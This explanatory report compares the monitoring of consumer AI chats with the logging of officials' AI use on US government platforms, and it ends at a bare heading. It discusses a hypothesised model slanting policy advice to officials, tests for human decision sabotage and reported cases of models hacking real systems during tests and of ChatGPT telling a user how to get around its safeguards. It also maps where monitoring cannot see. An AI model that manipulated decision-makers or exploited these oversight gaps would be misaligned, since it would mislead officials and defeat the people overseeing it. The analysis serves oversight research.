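# Monitoring of AI advice to officials compared with monitoring of consumer AI conversations

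## What does it mean to monitor an AI conversation?

Monitoring an AI conversation means keeping a record of what a person and an AI model wrote to each other and checking it for signs of harm. These models are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Members of the public use them through personal accounts, while governments and firms buy access for their staff under contract, often to the same or closely related models. For example, the US General Services Administration (GSA) runs a platform called USAi that gives federal employees tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Public Citizen's *New Federal AI Platform Risks Corporate Capture*.

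People often assume that officials' conversations with AI are closely monitored and that consumers' conversations mostly aren't. A private citizen at home and a finance minister at work might ask the same ChatGPT model, in the same words, whether the government should cut fuel tax while inflation is running at 4 per cent.

The citizen's conversation stays in her account until she deletes it. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from her identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI and its service providers store the text on their servers in the US and elsewhere. OpenAI says a limited number of staff and contractors may open it to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with support requests and faults, handle legal matters, or improve the model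 (unless she opts out).

The US Treasury, a documented example of the minister's case, uses ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. According to the *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), the system deletes chats after 30 days and uploaded files after 48 hours. Before deletion, a software connection called the Compliance API forwards prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to the Treasury's own Security Operations Center. Staff may also save chats in other Treasury systems, which have their own rules. OpenAI does not train its models on any of this data.

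So the developer holds the citizen's copy on its own terms, while the minister's copy belongs to the department and goes to its security staff. If the minister had used a personal phone, the developer would have held that conversation on its own terms too, and the department might have no copy. Freedom of information law would not necessarily require the department to get one. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* cites a US Supreme Court case, *Forsham v. Harris*, under which an agency generally need not retrieve privately held material that it never acquired.

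### Four steps

Now suppose the model slanted its answer toward a goal its user did not choose. Every statement in the answer might still be true. Monitoring would catch the slant only if four things happened.

1. Someone keeps a record. The record is a log: the prompts, the responses, and usually the time and the account. Retention is the length of time for which the holder keeps it, and it runs from indefinite (a saved ChatGPT conversation) down to nothing, under contracts that forbid the developer to keep any text once it has processed a request.
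2. Someone may read it. This takes permission as well as technical access. If the customer alone holds the encryption key, the developer cannot read the log however long it lasts.
3. The reader looks for the relevant fault. The reader may be a classifier, an automated system that sorts messages into categories such as "possible threat". Or a person, or another model, may read the recorded conversation through, which is transcript review.
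4. An alarm leads to action. Somebody has to receive the alert and have the authority to do something about it, such as warning the user or withdrawing the model.

Monitoring coverage is the share of conversations that pass all four. If each step's share is a fraction of what survived the step before, coverage is the product:

coverage = recorded × readable × checked for the fault × acted on

The last term is the share of checked conversations in which an alarm would lead to action. Some invented numbers show how the terms multiply when the fault is slanted advice.

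| | Full logs, no reader | Every chat scanned, for other faults | Partial logs, a sample read for slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Readable by someone | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Checked for slanted advice | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Alarm would lead to action | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |

The arrangement with the worst records is the only one with any coverage. Which step a defender improves also matters a good deal. In the right-hand column, recording everything would raise coverage from 2.4 to 4 per cent, whereas checking every readable conversation for slant would raise it to 24 per cent. Even 24 per cent would be an upper limit on what monitoring catches, because a reader can check a slanted answer and miss the slant.

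Figures for the reading step are scarce, and some are very low. The British Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the department's subject experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. The group is openly critical of the Home Office, and caseworkers presumably also read the summaries when they use them. But if expert checking is the safeguard, it covers at most 0.3 per cent of the summaries, however good the logs are.

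Anthropic has had the same problem with its own tests. During some evaluations, models had internet access they should not have had and used it to break into real systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, counts 141,006 occasions of unintended access and three incidents of hacking. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites Anthropic's own account that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and that the company started reviewing its test transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic was free to read the transcripts throughout, but did not spot the incident for about three months.

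### Watching the user or watching the model

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because a reader can look for two quite different kinds of fault in the same transcript. One is misuse, where the user uses the model in a harmful way. The other is bad conduct by the model itself, such as slanted advice.

Monitoring can detect misuse by officials. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threat-intelligence team caught state employees using Claude for surveillance work. One Chinese state security bureau had written an internal manual on the subject, and other officials were automating daily intelligence reports. But this kind of monitoring checks whether officials are using the model to spy, and does not test whether the model misleads them.

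Government customers also monitor their users, but for a different reason. The US Treasury's privacy assessment names the risk of unauthorised disclosure, since an employee might paste restricted or classified information into a prompt. A privacy assessment would be expected to focus on this, and Treasury staff may still read the answers critically. But a security centre that receives conversations for this purpose has no particular reason to check whether the advice on fuel tax was sound. GSA (2026) similarly says that USAi's logs are used for security, technical support, compliance and product improvement. It adds that nobody independently verifies the model's responses unless the business process that uses them includes a check. In Ireland, the enterprise minister, quoted in The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026), said that his staff "remain 100 per cent responsible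 for all outputs", which leaves them to check the advice they ask for.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) describes one design for monitoring the model's own conduct, in which a second model reads the exchange between a user and an AI agent and warns the user when the agent may be trying to persuade them. The second model cannot block anything. Developers also test for this sort of conduct in the laboratory. In earlier work on what it called human decision sabotage, Anthropic measured whether a model could steer people toward bad decisions without arousing suspicion. Such a test shows what a model can do but does not establish how the model behaved in actual use at a particular ministry.

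A misuse classifier would correctly not flag the fuel-tax question, since there is nothing wrong with asking it. A reader concerned with the model's conduct would want to know whether the answer left out the best argument against the option it favoured, and whether other people who supplied the same facts got different advice. The single transcript may not be enough to answer either question.

### Misalignment and the two routes to influence

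Misalignment is one possible reason a model would slant its advice. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, defines it as something in the model's processing that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical or clearly objectionable, and that affects, or could affect, what the model writes. The definition excludes honest mistakes and allows for misalignment that nobody can observe in the output.

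Defenders worry that such a model could use its advice to steer a few powerful people or to slightly influence a great many ordinary people.

The worry about powerful people has been written about in more detail. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 described "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model shapes the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers to push government action toward its own interests. Setting aside use at AI developers, the company thought that governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of behaviours to test for, lists signs of what it calls leadership manipulation, such as a model changing its style of persuasion with the user's apparent authority or giving different stakeholders different information.

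This threat is hypothesised, and no case of it has been documented. Anthropic found no goals in the model that would lead it to sabotage government decisions, and considered that largely sufficient to rule out the risk, since such sabotage would require frequent action across many contexts. The argument is reasonable but limited, because it rests partly on what the company calls "very lightweight assessments" of how the model might behave in government settings. Anthropic rated monitoring a weak mitigating factor here because it can see far less of what happens at third parties than inside the company.

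The argument also assumes that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for the model to sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says that credible evidence of such reliance would call the assessment into doubt, but it also says it has "limited visibility into government use", so it is badly placed to find that evidence. Outsiders have only indirect signs. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in public documents and found statistically significant signs in four of ten government-related sources by 2026, against a baseline near zero in 2021. This shows little more than adoption, since using AI to help draft documents falls short of relying on its advice. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic still listed the undermining of government decisions among eight pathways to catastrophe. As thezvi reports, the company rated the risk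 from misalignment low rather than very low because its uncertainty had grown.

An AI model could shift public opinion without advising a minister. If a model with 10 million users changed the views of one in a thousand on fuel tax, it would change 10,000 minds, and perhaps no single conversation would look odd. There is stronger evidence that conversations with models can change people's opinions than that any model is deliberately steering them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* cites an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues in which exposure to language models changed civilians' policy preferences. However, the paper cites it while discussing attitudes toward AI itself, and a change of mind after using a model does not show that the model was steering the user.

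### Five channels

Where anyone could look for either kind of influence depends on the channel that carried the conversation. Five matter here.

- Consumer accounts are personal accounts on public products. The developer holds the text and sets the rules for reading it. The volume is enormous: ChatGPT has over a billion active users, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).
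- Firms' contracts put the text under a separate agreement. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* excludes content that the company processes for business customers, and OpenAI does not train on that content by default.
- Government platforms include the Treasury's system and USAi, where each agency's administrators can see its logs for a limited time, as GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* explains. Some departments restrict what may enter the channel in the first place. The US health department, HHS, told staff in 2025 not to give ChatGPT internal deliberative or pre-decisional content, which would seem to cover a minister's half-formed thoughts on fuel tax.
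- Classified networks carry military and intelligence work, and outsiders can see least of them. Anthropic has listed operational planning and cyber operations among the national-security uses of Claude. The model may also differ from the public one: Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a lightly fine-tuned variant of a production model, meaning that the company gave it some further training. A clean record among consumers is therefore good but incomplete evidence about it.
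- Officials' personal accounts take public work through a consumer product. Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, as Tech.eu notes, while his successor told a freedom of information request that she had not used chatbots for ministerial business. When an official does use a personal account, the developer's consumer rules apply to the conversation, and nothing in the account need tell the developer that the person asking about fuel tax is in a position to change it.

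## Who watches consumer conversations, and for what?

Software does most of the monitoring, and it searches for harmful behaviour by the user. Suppose the citizen who asked ChatGPT about fuel tax returns after the budget and types that she wants to hurt the finance minister. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how such a message should be handled. Her tax question would go through the same system, but presumably it would not trigger any action.

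### From a message to the police

ChatGPT's own reply comes first, and OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with planning violence. Monitoring is a separate layer around the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the automated tools it uses:

- Classifiers work on text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).
- Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, so they should cope better when the harm depends on context.
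- Hash-matching reduces an uploaded file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. It can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued.
- Blocklists hold specific banned items. OpenAI takes some from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material online.

The citizen's threat would be a job for the classifiers and reasoning models. Other people can report content to OpenAI as well.

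OpenAI's public statements differ on whether a person reviews every flagged conversation. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, which implies that every flag gets a human reader. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which the company updated six days later, has the weaker wording that its team "may review flagged content", which would mean that an unknown share of flags gets one. The difference could just be loose drafting.

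The reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. He or she can dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer review, or find that the user broke the rules. OpenAI may then warn the user, limit the account or close it. For the worst offences, it also tries to ban the user's other accounts. Users can appeal, and most cases stay between the company and the user.

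A small number go on to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the risk. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. So the angry citizen might hear nothing, lose her account or get a visit from an officer, depending on how serious her messages looked in context.

In cases of self-harm, ChatGPT instead points the user to crisis services, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that parents often got an alert late, or never got one, when suicide, self-harm or eating disorders came up on teen accounts.

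OpenAI has recently given its software more power to act by itself. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) reports that when a user tries to get sexual material involving children, ChatGPT will remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Automatic action can reach far more conversations than a review team could, but some false alarms will affect users before anyone reviews them.

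Anthropic's process for Claude is broadly similar. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes proactive detection, user reports and account-level penalties. The company's Safeguards Team builds the detection systems and can warn, suspend or ban users. Anthropic says less in these transparency documents about when a person reads a flagged chat. The companies also cooperate on child protection. Kumari notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses sexual exploitation.

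### How much could people read?

OpenAI's usage paper reported about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025. The number is probably higher now that ChatGPT has over a billion active users, but the older count is good enough for a rough estimate.

The number of reviewers has to be an assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each reading for six hours a day and spending five minutes on a transcript, and suppose the average conversation contains five of the counted messages. Then:

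- 2.6 billion messages ÷ 5 = 520 million conversations a day
- 6 hours ÷ 5 minutes = 72 transcripts per reviewer per day
- 72 × 1,000 reviewers = 72,000 transcripts a day
- 72,000 ÷ 520 million ≈ 0.014 per cent, or about one conversation in 7,200

Under other assumptions, the reviewers could still read only a small share of conversations. If the average conversation had 20 messages, they could read one in 1,800. With ten times as many reviewers and the original five messages, they could read about one in 720. Reading every conversation would take more than seven million people.

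Reviewers would read the conversations that classifiers flag rather than a random sample, so their capacity limits how many conversations the classifiers can flag. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations would produce around 520,000 false alarms a day. Those false alarms alone would be about seven times what the 1,000 reviewers could read. To stay within capacity, the system would have to leave more than 99.98 per cent of conversations unflagged. A developer can achieve this by raising the threshold for a flag, but then the classifier misses more of the cases that look mild.

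Better classifiers ease the trade-off. Kumari reports OpenAI's claim that its new image classifier for child abuse material cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding roughly as many abusive ones. That would make each flagged image nearly twice as likely to be abusive, which matches the improvement OpenAI gives. These are early internal results, though, and an image classifier's performance may be weak evidence of how well software can judge an ambiguous conversation.

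Machine scanning of consumer chats is broad, and humans can read only a small fraction of them. OpenAI says it scans "at scale", but it doesn't say in those documents what share of messages goes through each tool, so the scanning may not be complete.

### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and has continued the series in later updates. The last column is calculated from the company's rounded figures.

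| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The last column shows how often Anthropic reversed a ban when the user appealed. This isn't a false alarm rate, because fewer than 4 per cent of the users banned in the latest period appealed. A fraudster with twenty accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may give up on the product instead.

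The number of bans is also at best a rough guide to danger. Anthropic (2026) includes bans for breaking its rules on supported regions, so some of the 1.45 million may be for nothing more than using Claude in a country where the company doesn't offer it. The total covers both commercial and consumer terms. It averages nearly 8,000 bans a day. About 110 of the imaginary reviewers above could check that many at five minutes per ban, but the figures don't show how many bans a person reviewed.

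Counts like these can rise because detection improves. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child abuse reports, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. Anthropic (2025) had described using hash-matching to find known abuse images, and the January 2026 update also mentions detection classifiers. The new classifiers seem a likelier explanation for much of the increase than an eightfold rise in abuse.

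According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of users reported may be lower, since OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content. Government agencies also sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of conversations or other material in those six months, up from 75 in the previous six.

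Police referrals are rarer. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this figure without breaking it down by country or type of threat, or giving an earlier quarter for comparison. At the message volume of June 2025, 200 referrals in three months would be one for every 1.2 billion messages. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories in support. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has committed only to publishing "relevant data", without specifying any statistics.

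Neither company's main transparency page gives the rates that would show how well the system works: the share of conversations that the software flags, the share of flags that a person reads, the false alarm rate and the share of real cases that the system misses. So even for misuse, which these systems exist to find, an outsider can't calculate the last two terms of the coverage formula from those pages. Both companies file separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, though Anthropic's covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

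### The Tumbler Ridge case

One case shows the whole process, including the final decision. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The basic sequence is undisputed. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, two weeks after the shooting. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's threshold for a referral was an imminent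 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

People inside the company apparently disagreed about that at the time. *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444 relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged managers to contact the Canadian authorities, but the managers decided against it.

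The courts are now considering who made the decision and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints from people who were present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. At least one complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police.

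The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban, but the company found the second account only after her name became public.

In the letter to Solomon, O’Leary described several changes, some of which OpenAI had already made:

- The referral criteria are more flexible. A user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
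- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account to the police. She dated the work on those criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI relaxed its threshold for referral while the banned account was still on file, and nothing in the letter suggests that it rechecked old bans against the new criteria. Solomon said OpenAI was willing to make changes but the government had not yet seen a detailed plan for them, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

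The software flagged the messages, people read them, and the company closed the account in response, so the case does not prove that nobody watches consumer chats properly. The dispute is about whether closing the account was enough. More scanning or more reviewers would not have changed the decision in June 2025, although better detection might have found the second account.

It is also hard to judge from one case whether the old threshold was unreasonable. That depends on how many other people wrote similar things that month and never hurt anyone, a number OpenAI has not given. A lower threshold sends police to more of those people's homes. OpenAI said it weighs the distress this can cause, which is easy to dismiss after a massacre. The new criteria would be easier to judge if the company had published its referrals for the quarters before the change.

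### What the scanners look for

Developers search consumer conversations for several kinds of harm, and the response differs between them.

| What the developer looks for | What may follow |
|---|---|
| Threats and planning of violence | Ban, police referral |
| Self-harm | Crisis resources, alert to a teenager's linked parent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Report to NCMEC, pause or ban |
| Fraud | Ban |
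| Cyberattacks and unlawful surveillance | Ban, published threat report |
| Influence operations | Ban, published threat report |

The last three rows mostly involve organised groups, and investigators may have to connect several accounts to understand the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) says OpenAI later banned romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who ran groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations, and a single subscriber who used Claude to build a surveillance platform. So this kind of monitoring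 can sometimes find quite sophisticated misuse.

Every category concerns something the user does or might do. In its April post, OpenAI lists threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, destruction of property and attempts to get around its safeguards, among others. None of the categories covers a model that manipulates the person it is talking to. The category for influence operations covers people who use ChatGPT to deceive the public. A reviewer can often recognise such an operation from the requests, because somebody has to ask for the fake posts. But if the model slanted its answer about fuel tax, the citizen's request would look ordinary.

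Self-harm comes closest to an exception, because there OpenAI worries about how ChatGPT replies as well as what the user writes. But the monitoring still looks for signs of distress in the user, so it would miss slanted advice given to a user who shows none.

The penalties have the same limitation. OpenAI's list runs from warnings and account restrictions to hiding search results and removing forum posts. These are sensible responses to harmful users or content, but banning the citizen would not correct a model that had misled her. OpenAI says it strengthens its models in response to observed usage, and developers study their models' behaviour in consumer chats through separate research. The published process has no step for reporting odd behaviour by ChatGPT, though a reviewer who noticed it could presumably tell a colleague.

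ChatGPT's replies have become an issue in some of the violence cases too. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI told the FBI about messages in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. His defence lawyer denies the charge and, Rijo reports, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, the omission would be important, because the replies might show whether ChatGPT discouraged or encouraged him.

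In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist then obtained some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had told the user how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If that is accurate, the model had behaved badly as well as the user. OpenAI's public statements about the June 2025 review cover only whether she had broken the usage policy and whether she was dangerous enough to report.

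Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". He was talking about violent users, but the conflict of interest would be worse with slanted advice. A developer that found its model manipulating people would have to admit that its main product is faulty, whereas banning a dangerous user loses it only one account.

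## What do governments record when their staff use AI, and can the developer see it?

On many government systems, the developer can't read the conversations, so its conflicts of interest matter less there than whether anyone else reads them. The best-documented example is USAi, the US government's shared platform. A privacy assessment published in June (GSA, 2026) describes what the platform keeps when GSA's own staff use it. Other agencies on USAi manage their own logs, so GSA's practice may not be typical.

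### Thirty days of raw text

If an official asks the fuel-tax question through a system like GSA's, the system stores her name, work email address, organisation and role. It also stores the prompt, any files she uploads, the response and any feedback she leaves on it. Stored timestamps and session identifiers show when she used the system and which messages belong together. A reviewer could reconstruct the whole conversation from these records.

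GSA keeps the raw text for 30 days, mainly for troubleshooting and security, and then deletes or sanitises it. A redacted copy stays on for analytics and product improvement, and GSA gives no end date for that copy. The assessment describes several ways of removing identities from data used in reports:

- Aggregation combines many users' data into totals and trends.
- Field removal deletes or masks usernames and email addresses.
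- Tokenisation replaces each name with a code that nobody can reverse. An analyst can still see that one person sent twenty messages, but not who it was.

The choice would matter to anyone looking for slanted advice. One suspected sign that a model is manipulating leaders is that it gives them different information from their staff. With the raw logs, a reviewer could compare how it answered a minister and a junior analyst who asked the same question. Totals wouldn't allow that comparison, though tokenised conversations might if they still showed each person's seniority. GSA doesn't say whether the redacted copies do.

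Thirty days is also short compared with the time it takes to make policy. If the official got her advice in March and the government announced a tax cut in an autumn budget, the raw record would have disappeared months before anyone outside the department had a reason to look at it.

Some text will last longer. Other software can exchange data with USAi, and any system that stores the conversations needs its own privacy assessment and retention schedule. Official records that staff create with the model follow the agency's usual records rules. But an official is more likely to file the finished briefing than the conversation used to write it, and the briefing won't show which arguments the model left out.

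There are decent reasons to delete records early, although doing so makes a slow investigation much harder. Staff may paste in personal details about members of the public, and GSA lists unnecessary retention and theft of the data among its privacy risks. A permanent archive of officials' private questions would also be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

### Who judges the advice?

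GSA limits access to its USAi data by role.

| Role | What the person can see or manage | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own prompts, uploads and responses | Ordinary login |
| Tenant administrator (runs GSA's part of the platform) | User accounts and settings | Management approval |
| Technical support | Troubleshooting logs and limited conversation data | Need to know, during an incident |
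| Security staff | Audit logs and security events | Authorisation by the security centre |
| Platform administrator | Operation of the platform as a whole | Agreement and assigned role |

Of these people, only the official who asked has a routine reason to read the whole answer. Support staff may see part of a conversation when something breaks. GSA says it doesn't regularly retrieve information by a person's name, so pulling up every answer one senior official received would presumably be unusual.

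The privacy policy that GSA wrote for the USAi trial lets administrators at each partner agency see that agency's conversation logs. Permitted uses of the logs include audits and outside oversight, and the policy mentions inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. An inspector general could therefore ask for the conversations, but would first have to suspect that a model's advice was slanted, and would have to ask before the logs expired.

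GSA says its system is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", and the reports it describes are consistent with that. Administrators can see how often each person uses the system, what feedback they left and what their use costs. Security staff get automated alerts when unusual activity crosses a set threshold. GSA doesn't list the thresholds, but they presumably concern things like strange logins or very large downloads. If a model always left out the best argument against a tax cut, none of those numbers would change.

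GSA's AI Oversight Committee approves types of use, such as drafting correspondence or summarising documents. GSA leaves it to users to check individual answers. It tells them to review the model's output before relying on it in official business, and trains them to report inaccuracies through the feedback mechanism. Its policy also restricts the use of the system for high-stakes decisions without appropriate oversight.

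So a check exists, but it relies on the person the model would be steering. User feedback is likely to work best for plain errors, such as a wrong inflation figure, but an official can't easily report that an argument is missing if she has never heard it.

The US Treasury forwards whole conversations to its security centre, whereas GSA lists only access logs and security events as going to its own. This gives the Treasury's security staff more to read, but they are looking for leaks and have no more reason than GSA's staff to judge the advice.

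### Can the developer see conversations on USAi?

The developer probably can't see what governments record, although GSA's two documents seem to conflict on this. GSA's trial privacy policy says that the model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. GSA's June assessment says that the agency shares prompts and responses with "AI Service Providers" so that the models can process them, under contracts that forbid training on the data.

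Both statements could be true. A model has to run on a computer that can read the prompt, but that computer doesn't have to belong to the developer. According to the trial policy, USAi runs its models with infrastructure providers authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services. If those cloud companies are the "service providers" in the assessment, they process the text and the developer never receives it. GSA doesn't name the providers in either document, so this is only the most likely reading.

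If this is right, OpenAI's scanning of consumer chats presumably doesn't extend to its models on USAi, so GSA would have to catch any employee who misused one. The developer would also miss any fault that appeared only in government work, such as a model giving worse advice whenever the prompt mentioned a ministerial briefing. It would have to rely on its own tests or wait for an agency to notice and report the problem.

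### The federal contract clause

GSA has also been drafting a standard clause for the AI that agencies buy through its contracts. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's purchasing regulations and overrides a supplier's usual terms where they conflict. It has gone through three versions in 2026, which differ in how they treat the developer's access.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning a supplier's staff could read prompts and responses only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. They would have to log and justify each occasion, and the government could see the log. These terms would still have let a developer read a suspicious conversation if the suspicion counted as an incident.

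The same draft would have weakened another of the developer's safeguards, the model's own refusals, by barring the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This rule was part of a broad licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the next draft narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract.

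That second draft appeared on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice in the Federal Register, set an August 3 deadline for comments and left open whether the agency would then make a formal rule or use a quicker procedure. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) described the new obligations as far more detailed and enforceable for the suppliers they covered.

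The June text was stricter about people reading government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the relevant passages. Suppliers had to install controls that prevented their own staff and any third party from viewing government data "during normal operations". The system had to take in data and generate responses "without human content review". Suppliers also had to keep audit logs that tracked the processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data".

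Such a log might record that an official sent a prompt at 10.14 and received 600 words at 10.15. This could help detect a break-in but would be useless for judging the advice. The agency could keep the text in its own logs, as GSA does on USAi. The supplier would normally have no text to read unless the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) authorised an exception.

The Coalition is a trade association of government suppliers, and most of its comments ask for lighter duties. But it found an important ambiguity about human access, and asked GSA whether the clause prohibited human review for safety, abuse moderation or quality assurance, including review directed by the government. Under the draft, an agency worried about slanted advice might have needed to grant special permission before its supplier could investigate.

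GSA issued the final clause on September 28, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and it took effect on October 19. Despite that title, the clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. The clause applies to new solicitations, but contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts, so models that agencies already use may stay under older terms for some time.

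| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases it covers | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Standard for the model's answers | Commercial efforts to meet "unbiased AI principles" | Supplier must ensure the principles | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
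| Logs and metadata | Mostly government data | Mostly government data | Outside the definition of the model's outputs |

It isn't clear that the final clause kept June's near-ban on human reading. It requires suppliers to protect government data against unauthorised access, keep it separate from other customers' data, and hold it on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services unless the contracting officer consents to another arrangement. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also lists encrypted transmission and audit logging. These duties alone would not stop an authorised safety team at the developer from reading a flagged conversation, but they don't entitle the team to read it.

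The change to logs may give developers slightly more to study, such as how often and when an agency uses a model, but the benefit could be small. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause also defines "government usage context" as information that is created by the government's use of AI and reveals how the government works or hints at its non-public activities. GSA evidently had revealing metadata in mind, and usage figures don't measure the quality of the advice anyway.

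### Testing for bias without reading the answers

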